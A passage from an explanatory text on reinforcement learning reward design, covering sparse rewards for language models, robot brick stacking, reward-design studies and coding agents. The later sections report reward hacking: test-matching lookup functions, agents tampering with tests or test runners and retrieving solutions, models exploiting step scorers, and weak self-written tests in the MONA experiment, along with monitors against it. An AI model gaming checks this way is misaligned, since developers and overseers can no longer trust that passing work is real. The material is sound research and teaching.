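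Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, directly tested the role of the starting probability. They rewarded several small models for producing one exact sentence, a garbled version of the box-of-chocolates line from the film *Forrest Gump*. The task has no practical use, but it let them measure how often a model produced the sentence before and after training with a sparse reward. They also made versions of each model that had been trained on the sentence beforehand.

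| Model | Unmodified: before | Unmodified: after | With practice: before | With practice: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |

The largest model never produced the sentence, so it never received a reward and did no better than the smallest. Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 steps, then improved rapidly.

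A second experiment used a single 2025 AIME problem, which asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The left side factors into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$. One factor is zero for 67 pairs and the other for 51, and both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 117. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct found it in 3.9% of attempts. Training with a reward for the right answer raised this to only 10.2%. When another language model also gave credit for reaching five intermediate results, the success rate rose to 92.2%.

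Qwen2-7B's success rate on the sentence rose from 3.5% to nearly 100%, while the success rate on the mathematics problem started slightly higher and stalled at 10%. Coverage alone does not explain this difference. When a model produces the sentence, every token is correct, but a correct solution to the mathematics problem may contain detours and errors, so a single success gives less information about what to repeat. This may be why partial credit helped so much.

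Partial credit did not help a version of the model that Clay and colleagues had trained against the right answer. That version learned to reach more of the intermediate results, but its success rate stayed at 0%.

### Does this training add abilities?

In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning on checked answers mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do. Their main evidence came from comparing models on *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. For a problem with success rate *p*, the chance of this is $1-(1-p)^k$, the formula used above with *k* = 16. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had a large number of attempts.

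An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems in 2% of attempts. After training, it solves 60 of them in 90% of attempts and never solves the other 40. Its pass@1 has risen from 2% to 54%, but its pass@256 has fallen from 99% to 60%. Training has made the model favor methods that work for most of the problems and abandon the unusual ones that the other 40 need.

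Researchers at NVIDIA came to the opposite conclusion with ProRL, also in 2025. They trained a small model for much longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the base model failed however many attempts it had.

Some later evidence supports Yue and colleagues. Rulin Shao and colleagues found that even random rewards could improve the mathematics scores of Qwen models, and Clay and colleagues reproduced this by training on 100 mathematics prompts. A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so the gain must have come from what the model already knew. A higher score after training therefore does not by itself prove that a model has learned something new. Random rewards are not a general substitute for correct ones, however, because the same training cut OLMo 3's score on school mathematics problems from 86% to about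 32%.

Clay and colleagues present their result with partial credit as evidence to the contrary, since the model learned to solve a problem it had rarely solved before. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the base model's success rate was already 3.9%. At that rate, it would solve the problem at least once in 128 attempts 99% of the time, so by the pass@k measure it already had the ability. The models that started at exactly 0% never produced the right answer or the exact sentence under any reward for which the paper gives figures.

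When *k* is large, a base model that makes many varied guesses can gain pass@k credit for problems it cannot solve, unless someone also checks the reasoning. On the AIME, 256 random guesses per problem would include the right answer for 23% of the problems. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a pass@1 of 79.8% and a pass@64 of 90.0% for DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero. The small gap shows that the trained model is consistent, but we would also need the base model's pass@64 to tell whether training extended the range of problems the model can solve.

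Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability, because on long problems, making many small skills more reliable can look exactly like gaining a large one. In the earlier example of a solution with 20 decisions, suppose training raises the chance of getting each one right from 50% to 90%. The model could already make each decision correctly, and training has only made it more reliable, but its success rate on the whole problem rises from one in a million to 12%. In a test with 256 attempts, the problem would almost certainly appear impossible for the base model and easy for the trained one.

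The SWE-bench failure is equally consistent with Verma's view that reinforcement learning only sharpens skills a model already has and with the view that it can also add new ones. A model that receives no gradient does not learn at all, so neither effect could have appeared.

### Starting from partial solutions

If a model never solves a problem from the beginning, a trainer can give it the first part of a correct solution and have it write the rest. The trainer reveals less of the solution as the model improves. This is the backward algorithm used on Montezuma's Revenge, applied to text. It suits language models well because they can be reset perfectly. Placing half a solution in the prompt puts the model in the same state as if it had written that half itself.

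Suppose a solution has 20 decisions and the model gets each right 70% of the time. Suppose also that practice raises this to 95% for the decisions it has trained on. The trainer moves the starting point back by five decisions at a time:

| Decisions revealed | Already practised | Success rate of one attempt | Chance of any success in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, without a curriculum | 0 | 0.08% | 1.3% |
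| 15 | 0 | 17% | 95% |
| 10 | 5 | 13% | 89% |
| 5 | 10 | 10% | 82% |
| 0 | 15 | 8% | 73% |

At every stage most groups contain a success, whereas without the curriculum nearly all of them are rows of zeros.

Foster and colleagues also prove that if an algorithm can explore from partial responses, and the best policy has a suitably simple form, the computation required depends on how likely the base model is to choose each good next token rather than how likely it is to write a whole good response. If a solution takes 20 decisions and the model has even odds of getting each one right, the coverage coefficient is about a million for whole responses and 2 for individual tokens.

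Starting from partial solutions avoids multiplying many small chances together, but it does not help with a single step that the model would almost never take. If a proof begins with a step that the model produces one time in a million, the model can learn everything after that step from partial solutions and still fail when it has to start from the beginning. The method also requires a correct solution for every training problem, and what the model learns has to carry over to problems without one.

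Zhiheng Xi and colleagues trained language models this way in 2024, moving the starting point back from the end of a worked solution. QuestA, a method from 2025, includes part of a solution in the question as a hint during training but not during testing.

When a stronger model can already solve the problems, imitating it may take less compute than reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter base model with reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 updates, and it scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME. The same base model scored 72.6% when they instead trained it to imitate examples from a set of 800,000 that they had generated with DeepSeek-R1. Imitation moves the exploration problem to the stronger model, which must already have found the solutions.

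Verma proposes a mixture for the SWE-bench tasks called *on-policy distillation*, in which the smaller model makes its own attempts and is trained to match a stronger model's probabilities for every token. The smaller model therefore gets feedback at each step even if all its attempts fail. The best tasks for training are those that the stronger model can solve and the smaller one cannot. Verma tried the method only on school mathematics, where the smaller model was already nearly as good as the stronger one and gained about one percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance.

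### PriorZero: language priors in text adventures

In R1-Zero, the language model is the whole agent, whereas *PriorZero* (Xiong, Pu and colleagues, 2026) uses one only to suggest what a game-playing agent should try first. The agent, UniZero, learns a model of the game and plans by *tree search*, which means it simulates many sequences of moves and then chooses the next move that the search favoured most. Early in training, UniZero has not yet learned which moves are better, and in the text adventure Zork it may have more than 50 to choose from.

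The language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, reads the recent history of the game, writes a neutral description of the situation and then gives a probability to each available action. The search combines these with UniZero's own probabilities:

$$P(a) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{WM}}(a) + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{LLM}}(a)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{WM}}$ comes from UniZero, $\pi_{\text{LLM}}$ comes from the language model, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Suppose there are 50 actions, UniZero gives each 2%, and the language model gives "open the trapdoor" 60%. The combined probability is 31%, so the search explores that action early and frequently. An action to which the language model gives 0% still keeps 1%, so if the language model is wrong about the right action, the search is delayed in trying it but not prevented from doing so.

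The language model influences only the first move of each simulated sequence, because later positions in the search are lists of numbers inside UniZero's model of the game, with no text for a language model to process. UniZero has to determine without the language model's help whether opening the trapdoor leads to progress.

Both parts learn as they play. After every 2,000 updates to UniZero, the language model receives 200. Its training signal for an action is

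$$A = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^n v(z_{t+n}) - v(z_t)$$

where $v(z_t)$ is UniZero's estimate of the future reward from the position at time *t*. The sum contains the rewards of the next *n* moves, and the estimate $v(z_{t+n})$ stands in for everything after that. An action can therefore earn credit for reaching a more promising position long before the game awards any points, which GRPO cannot do with a single reward at the end.

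Xiong and colleagues compared PriorZero with plain UniZero on four text adventures, with three runs each. PriorZero reached high scores much earlier in Acorncourt and Omniquest. Omniquest has long stretches without any reward, so good first guesses should matter most there. In Detective, UniZero improved faster at first, but PriorZero later overtook it. In Zork, PriorZero finished with a higher score. A language model that chose actions by itself stayed at a low score on Detective, as did one that learned directly from the game's rewards.

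Guo and colleagues also tried tree search while developing DeepSeek-R1, but gave it up. Tree search is easier in text adventures, because the game supplies a list of valid actions. A search over the tokens of a mathematical solution has far more branches, and they could not train a network to judge partial solutions well enough to guide the search.

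## Robot block stacking: rewarding success versus rewarding progress

DeepSeek could reward R1-Zero for correct final answers because the model was sometimes right from the start. A robot arm that begins with random movements doesn't have these early successes, so designers often add rewards for progress. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) did this for a simulated arm that had to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. With one version of the reward, the arm flipped the brick over instead of stacking it.

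### The flipped brick

Each attempt lasted 7.5 seconds, divided into 150 steps. In the simplest version, the arm received a reward of 1 for each step on which the bricks were stacked and 0 otherwise. It learned nothing, because random movements almost never pick up a brick and place it on another.

Popov and colleagues then added a reward of 0.25 for having the brick at least 3 cm above the table, which was supposed to mean that the arm was holding it. At one stage, their program measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, so the arm could earn the reward by turning the brick over. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) identifies this point as the brick's underside.

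The effect depends on what else the reward includes. Suppose flipping the brick takes 30 steps, lifting it takes 50, and placing it on the other brick takes 40 more. Suppose also that the height reward stops once the bricks are stacked. Without discounting, the returns are:

| Behaviour | Height reward only | Height and success | Success only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the brick alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
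| Flip it | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Lift it and hold it | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Stack it | 10 | 70 | 60 |

With the height reward alone, flipping is the best policy. With both rewards, stacking is best by a wide margin, but an arm that is still learning may not discover this. If an attempt to stack succeeds with probability *p*, and otherwise the brick falls and earns nothing more, the attempt earns $10 + 60p$ on average. That is more than the 30 earned by flipping only if *p* is above 1/3. An arm that succeeds 5% of the time averages 13 when it tries to stack.

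With the success reward alone, an attempt has an expected reward of $60p$, which is better than flipping however small *p* is. But if *p* is one in a million, the arm will probably never succeed during training, and so never learn that attempting is better.

Popov and colleagues ran into two other problems with their progress rewards. In one case, the arm learned a grip that worked for lifting but not for stacking. In another, it did not stack the brick because the reward for holding it stopped before the reward for stacking began. The arm learned the whole task from the ordinary starting position only when the researchers added rewards that rose smoothly as the gripper approached the brick and as the brick approached its target.

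### Specification fidelity

Sutton and Barto advise rewarding what the agent should achieve, not how it should achieve it, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook gives much the same advice. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) defend this advice by distinguishing outcomes people want from behaviour that usually leads to them. A driver may want both low fuel costs and few collisions, and if the reward weights the two correctly, giving up some of one for the other is worthwhile. But nobody values staying in the middle of the lane for its own sake, so an agent rewarded for it may sacrifice something people do want.

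A success reward also requires fewer guesses. For the stacking task, the designer has to define when one brick is on top of another. Popov and colleagues' full reward also needed definitions of reaching and grasping, two distance formulas, and a size for each reward. A mistake in any of these can change which behaviour has the highest return.

Defining success still takes care. A success reward based only on the height of the brick's underside would have had the same flaw as the progress reward because, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, a flipped brick also has a high underside. The test should also check that the brick is the right way up and that its underside lines up with the top of the other brick.

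*Specification fidelity* is how closely maximising a reward matches what its designer wanted. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$, and let $J_D(\pi)$ measure how good the designer considers that policy. The strict version of the claim for success rewards is that

$$\arg\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \subseteq \arg\max_\pi J_D(\pi)$$

The condition is that every policy that is best under the reward is also best for the designer. If the designer cares only about how long the bricks stay stacked, the height reward in the table fails it and the other two rewards meet it.

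The condition concerns only the best policies, so a reward can meet it while ranking all other policies badly or giving an agent no help in learning. Knox and colleagues suggest a stricter test, in which the reward must rank any two behaviours as people would. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of this agreement and warns that it is unreliable if people's stated preferences do not reflect what they believe.

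### How people design rewards

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 experts, 92% of whom said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. To study the consequences, the researchers used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The goal is to be fed for as many of the 200 steps as possible. A reward assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

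Thirty people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. All the available algorithms could learn from a reward of 1 for each step on which the agent was fed, but 97% of participants added other rewards or penalties. The best policy under 83% of the final rewards achieved the goal as well as possible when food and water were in neighbouring corners. This fell to 47% when they were in opposite corners, so the other 53% of rewards failed to specify the task in general.

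Most participants chose the four numbers by judging how good each situation was, without adding up the rewards over an episode. One gave 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry and not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed and thirsty, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. If the food is nine steps from the water, the best policy under this reward is to keep drinking and never eat. Even if the agent doesn't get thirsty on the way to the food, a round trip earns about $9 \times 0.3 = 2.7$ on the way there and 10 during ten steps of eating, then loses 9 on the way back, for a total of 3.7 over 28 steps. Staying by the water for 28 steps earns about 4.8, even if the agent is thirsty for a tenth of them.

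Trial and error can also produce a reward that works only with the algorithm used to test it. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well Q-learning achieved the goal with each. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced a nearly unrelated ranking (correlation 0.07).

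Some of the rewards that matched the goal most closely were also the easiest to learn from. Among 107 rewards written by participants, one that simply rewarded being fed worked best with both PPO and A2C, another policy-gradient method. With Q-learning and a discount of 0.99, the best reward was 0.5 for each fed step and −0.05 for each hungry one, which ranks policies in the same order as the goal. But the agent in this grid can find food by chance, so the result may not apply to tasks like stacking.

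Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. At least 13 rewarded behaviour that was only a means to good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. For nine of the ten papers they studied in detail, Knox and colleagues could compare the return for a car that crashes halfway to its destination with the return for a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return.

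They also calculated how many crashes per kilometre it would take for each reward to score driving below leaving the car parked. The lowest of the nine rates was about 2,000 times their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. One of the nine papers was about a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. All eight research teams that described how they designed their rewards had used trial and error.

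*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat its reward as evidence of what the designer wants, given the situations the designer had in mind. The agent then acts cautiously in unfamiliar situations instead of maximising the reward literally. Booth and colleagues think their results support this approach, since many participants wrote rewards that worked in some layouts and failed in others.

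### What a success reward leaves out

A reward for success alone would also do badly on the driving tests. If the car receives 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise, crashing and staying parked both give a return of 0, so any policy that sometimes arrives ranks above staying parked, even if it crashes 999 times out of 1,000.

The designer can fix this by adding a penalty *c* for a crash. Driving then has a higher return than staying parked only if the car completes more than *c* trips for every crash. If the acceptable rate is one crash per million completed trips, *c* has to be a million. This penalty fits the advice to reward outcomes, since a crash is an outcome, but an untrained agent could learn from it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value during training.

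The same problem affects any outcome the designer leaves out of the reward. A reward for stacked bricks is the same whether the robot sets a brick down gently or slams it into place. The reward in Ecoffet and colleagues' shelf task treated throws and gentle placements alike. Suppose one robot succeeds 95% of the time and puts the brick back on the table when it fails, while another succeeds 96% of the time and breaks its gripper when it fails. The second robot scores higher on the success reward, although most owners would prefer the first.

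Success rewards also give all failures the same return. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) notes that a pass-or-fail score is the same for an agent that made no progress on a website and one that met most, but not all, of the requirements. The paper therefore divides each task into subgoals and records the share completed after each step, so the score falls if the agent undoes a completed subgoal.

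Finally, a reward with the right best policy is of little use if training never gets near that policy. In the stacking task, the success reward met the condition for fidelity, but the arm trained with it could not stack. In the Hindsight Experience Replay experiments, success rewards beat distance rewards only with relabelling.

As an alternative to a progress reward, Popov and colleagues tried starting episodes at random points along the route taken by an arm that could already stack. With these starting points, the success reward alone was enough. The arm learned the task within a million steps in all ten training runs, equivalent to less than an hour of practice on 16 robots. Starting some episodes with the brick already in the gripper, and the rest with both bricks on the table, was not enough. Starting along a successful route requires a demonstrator or a trained policy, but it avoids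 having to define progress.

### Progress rewards that keep the best policy

Potential-based shaping, which also came up in the discussion of the combination lock, gives feedback on progress without changing the best policy. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, gives their formula for the extra reward:

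$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

The designer can choose any function $\phi$ to score how promising a state is. Over an episode of *T* steps, all the intermediate scores cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0)$$

If the final state always has a score of zero, only $-\phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent cannot affect its starting state, so the shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount.

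In the stacking task, suppose $\phi$ is 0.25 whenever the program registers the brick as held and zero otherwise. Without discounting, flipping the brick earns 0.25 once, and the agent loses that 0.25 when the episode ends. Flipping therefore earns a total of 0 instead of 30, even though the program still measures the wrong point. The same cancellation removes the incentive to go in circles. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that kept circling to hit the same targets because each hit earned a reward.

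The guarantee applies to whatever reward the designer starts with, including any flaws in it. Osei tested a cleaning robot whose reward depended on how many squares a sensor registered as clean. The robot could carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. Osei added potential-based shaping to guide the robot towards the dirt and the bin, but after 500 episodes the robot hid two of the four patches of dirt and delivered none to the bin. A second agent, trained with demonstrations of proper cleaning and penalties for hiding dirt or failing to deliver it, delivered two patches and hid none. Both agents trained on a single layout.

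Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, avoid having to write a score by hand. Their method compares the agent's successful and failed episodes, then uses the reward

$$r_h(s,a) = r^{\text{out}}(s) + \lambda\,\text{clip}_\beta\!\left(\log\frac{w_h^+(s,a)}{w_h^-(s,a)}\right)$$

Here $r^{\text{out}}$ is the success reward, $w_h^+(s,a)$ is the share of successful episodes that included action *a* in state *s* at step *h*, and $w_h^-(s,a)$ is the same share for failed episodes. The clip keeps the logarithm of $w_h^+/w_h^-$ between $-\beta$ and $\beta$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. If a grip occurs in 80% of successes and 10% of failures, the logarithm is about 2.1. A flip that occurs only in failures gets the minimum, $-\beta$. In large tasks, a neural network trained to tell successful episodes from failed ones estimates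 the ratio.

Tsao and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises this reward also maximises the success reward, provided that actions always have the same results. Suppose the agent follows steps from past successes and then leaves them for a path that fails. From then on, it gets the minimum reward at every step. If it had continued along the successful route, it would have received at least the minimum at every step, plus 1 for succeeding, so the failing policy does not maximise this reward.

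The proof does not cover environments with randomness, where an action may have led to success only by luck. The method also needs at least one success before it can guide the agent. Tsao and colleagues focused on robot policies that already had some skill from earlier training. Their reward roughly doubled training speed for $\pi_0$, a pretrained robot model, and worked on some tasks where the success reward alone failed.

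### When high progress ends in failure

Much of the agent's return from flipping the brick came from receiving the same reward on every step. *ViStep-RL* (2026), a method for training agents on long visual tasks, rewards only changes in progress. Suppose an agent completes a subgoal worth a tenth of the task at step 20 of 50. A reward for the level of progress would give it 0.1 on each of the 31 steps from 20 to 50, or 3.1 in total, while a reward for changes gives it 0.1 once. If the agent loses the subgoal and completes it again, its total reward does not increase.

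*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar reward for agents that carry out tasks on simulated websites. The agent receives 1 for finishing the task plus half of any change in its progress score, which runs from 0 to 1, minus small penalties. Unlike potential-based shaping, this reward lets the agent keep what it earned for progress when it fails. Ignoring the penalties, an agent that always stops at 80% progress gets 0.4. An agent that sometimes finishes and otherwise loses all its progress gets 1.5 when it finishes and 0 when it doesn't. The second agent has to finish more than about 27% of the time to get a higher average return, even though the first never finishes.

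Zhang and colleagues tested how well progress scores predict success by measuring the *high-progress failure rate*, the share of runs with a final score above 0.8 that nevertheless failed. They compared three ways of scoring progress, using runs from partly trained agents:

| How the score measures progress | Finding |
|---|---|
| Visible activity, such as clicks and edits to forms | Many failed runs scored highly |
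| A language model's judgement of the page | Better, but it overrated pages that looked right when the hidden data was wrong |
| Checks on the website's database | Much lower high-progress failure rate, with scores close to the actual chance of success |

For a task to buy a wireless mouse for under $30, the database checks include whether the right product is in the cart and whether the site recorded the order. A score of 0.7 on these checks corresponded to roughly a 70% chance of success, so even an accurate progress score leaves many failures among runs that look nearly finished. The comparison also used agents that had not finished training, and with more training, agents could find weaknesses in a score that these agents missed.

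Agents trained with the progress reward, which was based on database checks, finished 58.7% of tasks on simulated websites they had not seen before, compared with 42.6% for agents trained without it. The gains on three outside benchmarks were smaller. Success rose from 37.2% to 43.8% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and from 14.7% to 18.6% on WebArena, where the margins of error overlapped.

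## Coding agents rewarded for passing tests

Like the database checks on simulated websites, software tests check results directly, by running a program and comparing its output with the right answer. Developers of *coding agents*, language models that write and edit software, therefore often give a reward of 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. This reward gives no credit for apparent progress, so it avoids the kind of mistake that led the robot arm to flip its brick, but an agent can still pass the tests without doing the task.

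### A program that recognises its tests

Suppose an agent has to write a function that takes the three sides of a triangle and returns True if at least two of them are equal. There are four tests. The sides (3, 3, 5) and (7, 2, 7) should give True, while (3, 4, 5) and (6, 8, 9) should give False. This function passes all four:

```python
def is_isosceles(x, y, z):
    return (x, y, z) in [(3, 3, 5), (7, 2, 7)]
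```

The function only looks up the test answers, so it returns False for (4, 4, 6) and almost every other isosceles triangle. The agent still gets a reward of 1, the same as it would for a function that compares the sides.

The developer wants a function that works for any triangle. The outcome is the function the agent wrote, including how it handles untested triangles. The *verifier*, a program or rule that checks whether a result is correct, tests the function on only four triangles, and the reward depends only on the result of that check. A sparse reward removes the designer's guesses about which steps lead to success, but it does not protect against a verifier that passes wrong programs. Both functions maximise the reward and only one is what the developer wanted, so the reward fails the strict condition for specification fidelity.

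The agent's learning then depends largely on which kind of success it finds more often. Suppose that on a harder problem it writes a proper solution in 1% of attempts and a lookup table in 4%. About 15% of groups of 16 attempts will contain at least one proper solution, and 48% will contain at least one lookup table. Each time a lookup table is rewarded, the agent becomes more likely to write another.

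Extra tests help only if they cover the cases that matter. About 4.5% of triangles with whole-number sides up to 100 are isosceles, counting different orders of the sides separately. The lookup function answers False to nearly everything, so it would fail on any new isosceles triangle but still pass 20 randomly chosen tests about 40% of the time.

With partial credit for each random test passed, the same function would earn about 95% of the full reward. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that partial credit did not significantly change reward hacking compared with an all-or-nothing reward.

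### Shortcuts in training and in evaluation

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, gives detailed rates for one of the team's own models. The training tasks were built from real fixes on GitHub, like those in SWE-bench. An automated reviewer went through the agent's commands and edits, looking for behaviour that could earn the reward without ordinary debugging:

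| What the agent did | Share of attempts | Pass rate of those attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted its code to tests it could see | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searched the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tailored its changes to the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampered with the program that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looked up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Tampered with the tests or their expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
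| Retrieved the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |

The pass rate over all attempts was 60.0%. Retrieving the solution was clearly associated with success, but most of these shortcuts had below-average pass rates. This may be because the team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and blocked internet access for tasks that did not need it. Agents may also try shortcuts mainly when they are stuck, so a below-average pass rate does not prove that a shortcut was useless.

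These figures measure what the agent did on its training tasks, but not whether the reward taught it that behavior. To find out, the team tested the model on three versions of SWE-bench as reinforcement learning progressed. The pass rate could keep rising while a growing share of passes relied on shortcuts. Late in training, the share of tasks the model passed without a detected shortcut fell sharply.

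In a second training run, a monitor examined the record of each attempt and penalised suspicious steps, such as opening the original fix on GitHub. The results on the benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Ordinary training: all passes | Ordinary training: passes without a detected shortcut | With monitor: all passes | With monitor: passes without a detected shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8% | 36.5% | 65.7% | 65.0% |
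| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5% | 50.7% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 54.0% | 33.4% | 50.4% | 50.3% |

Ordinary training gives higher pass rates on all three benchmarks, but on SWE-bench Verified more than half of its passes involved a detected shortcut. Some of those attempts might have succeeded without the shortcut. The figures for the monitored model may be too favourable, because the model was trained against the same monitor that measured the shortcuts, and any shortcut the monitor missed counts as an honest pass.

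How often a model takes shortcuts also depends on the benchmark. The model from ordinary training tried them in 51% of attempts on SWE-bench Verified and in about 31% on each of the other two. Models other than Qwen also take shortcuts. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep building on their own code, cites 2025 reports of reward hacking by leading models on coding and optimisation tasks. In one, OpenAI researchers studied a model during training, and in another, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested finished models.

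### DeepSeek's case against scoring the steps

DeepSeek's researchers had more confidence in tests, and their *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes checks by fixed rules, including test cases for programs, as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". Its example is LeetCode, a website of self-contained programming exercises. An agent that repairs a whole software project can usually run commands and change files, which gives it many more ways to interfere with the tests. *DeepSeek-R1* says that slow testing had kept the company from using much reinforcement learning on software engineering, so its experience came mostly from self-contained exercises.

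The alternative was a *process reward*, which usually comes from a process reward model, a network that scores the quality of each intermediate step in a solution. Guo and colleagues give three reasons for not using such a model to train R1-Zero. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, checking whether a step is correct is difficult, since automatic labels can be poor and human labels are expensive. Third, they think a model will inevitably learn to exploit the scorer, and retraining the scorer takes additional resources. They still found such scorers useful for ranking finished answers.

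Unlike R1-Zero, DeepSeek-R1 was trained on learned scores for general helpfulness and safety, where no rule could check the answer. The researchers used these scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. They argue that learned scores are easier to exploit than rules, which can be true even if rules also make mistakes.

Later evidence supports them on learned scores. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) studied the common practice of multiplying step scores to get one reward. Ten steps that score 0.95 each give 0.60, but if the scorer wrongly gives one of them 0.1, the product falls to 0.06. On a fairly easy set of mathematics problems, the products matched correctness reasonably well. On harder sets, many correct solutions received low scores.

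They then trained models on the product alone. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 31% on school mathematics problems, compared with 71% when trained on correct answers. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the two rewards gave almost the same result, 92.0% and 92.3%.

Agrawal and colleagues had a different scorer grade the solutions to find out whether high scores reflected good reasoning. A model trained on the product had learned to produce whatever the training scorer rated highly, averaging 0.51 with that scorer but only 0.03 with the other.

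Their own method, VeriGate, uses the reward for correct answers whenever a group contains both right and wrong attempts. It uses step scores only when every attempt fails and the reward therefore gives GRPO no training signal. Such groups are common on hard problems. On one difficult set, the smaller model failed every attempt at 83% of the problems before training and at 78% after one pass through the data.

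The model trained with VeriGate averaged 0.20 with the training scorer and 0.14 with the other, a much smaller gap. But both models answered fewer than 2% of the problems in this comparison correctly, so the higher scores from the second scorer did not come with more correct answers. The paper also reports an average gain of about 12% over ordinary GRPO for the larger model. Most of it comes from the AIME, where the score rose from 6.7% to 10%, or one more problem out of 30.

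Some models have exploited step scores in cruder ways. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), one model learned to give empty or nonsensical answers that scored highly, and another to write a single step and stop. *Stop Summation* (2025) traces some one-step answers to a formula that penalised solutions with more steps. Adding a reward for correct answers helped, but training still collapsed after 365 updates when the experimenters doubled the weight of the process reward. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes an agent whose process reward kept rising after its success rate had begun to fall.

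### The case against optimising outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, worry more about rewarding outcomes, because ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens any sequence of steps that ends in a high reward, including one that works by undermining a later check. They call this *multi-step reward hacking* when no single step is enough for the hack to work. They expect it to become harder to detect as AI systems find plans that people do not understand.

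Scoring each step does not remove this incentive if the agent also gets credit for later rewards. It then learns steps that look good and also lead to a high reward at the end. Farquhar and colleagues' method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), cuts the connection between a step and the rewards that follow it. At step *i*, the two methods maximise:

$$\text{ordinary training: } r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \cdots \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_i + r_i^A$$

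Here $r_i$ is the immediate reward. The approval $r_i^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without observing the outcome. The agent can still follow a long plan, but only if the overseer can see why each step is useful.

The main experiment used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model. The model first wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. The tests earned a reward of up to 0.1, and the program earned up to 1, depending on how many of those tests it passed.

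In the triangle problem, the model could write ten tests with no isosceles triangles. Every test would be correct, and a program that always returned False would pass them all, for a total reward of 1.1. Suppose the model's honest program would pass 80% of a thorough set of tests, for a total of 0.9. Ordinary training then favours the easy tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on that step's own reward of 0.1, which is the same for both sets, so it gives the model no reason to prefer either set.

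Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times with the same rewards. Ordinary training led models to write tests that all had the same correct output, as in this example. It earned more of the measured reward than MONA but did worse on a separate set of good tests. Models in both groups wrote such tests at some point during training, but only ordinary training made them do it regularly.

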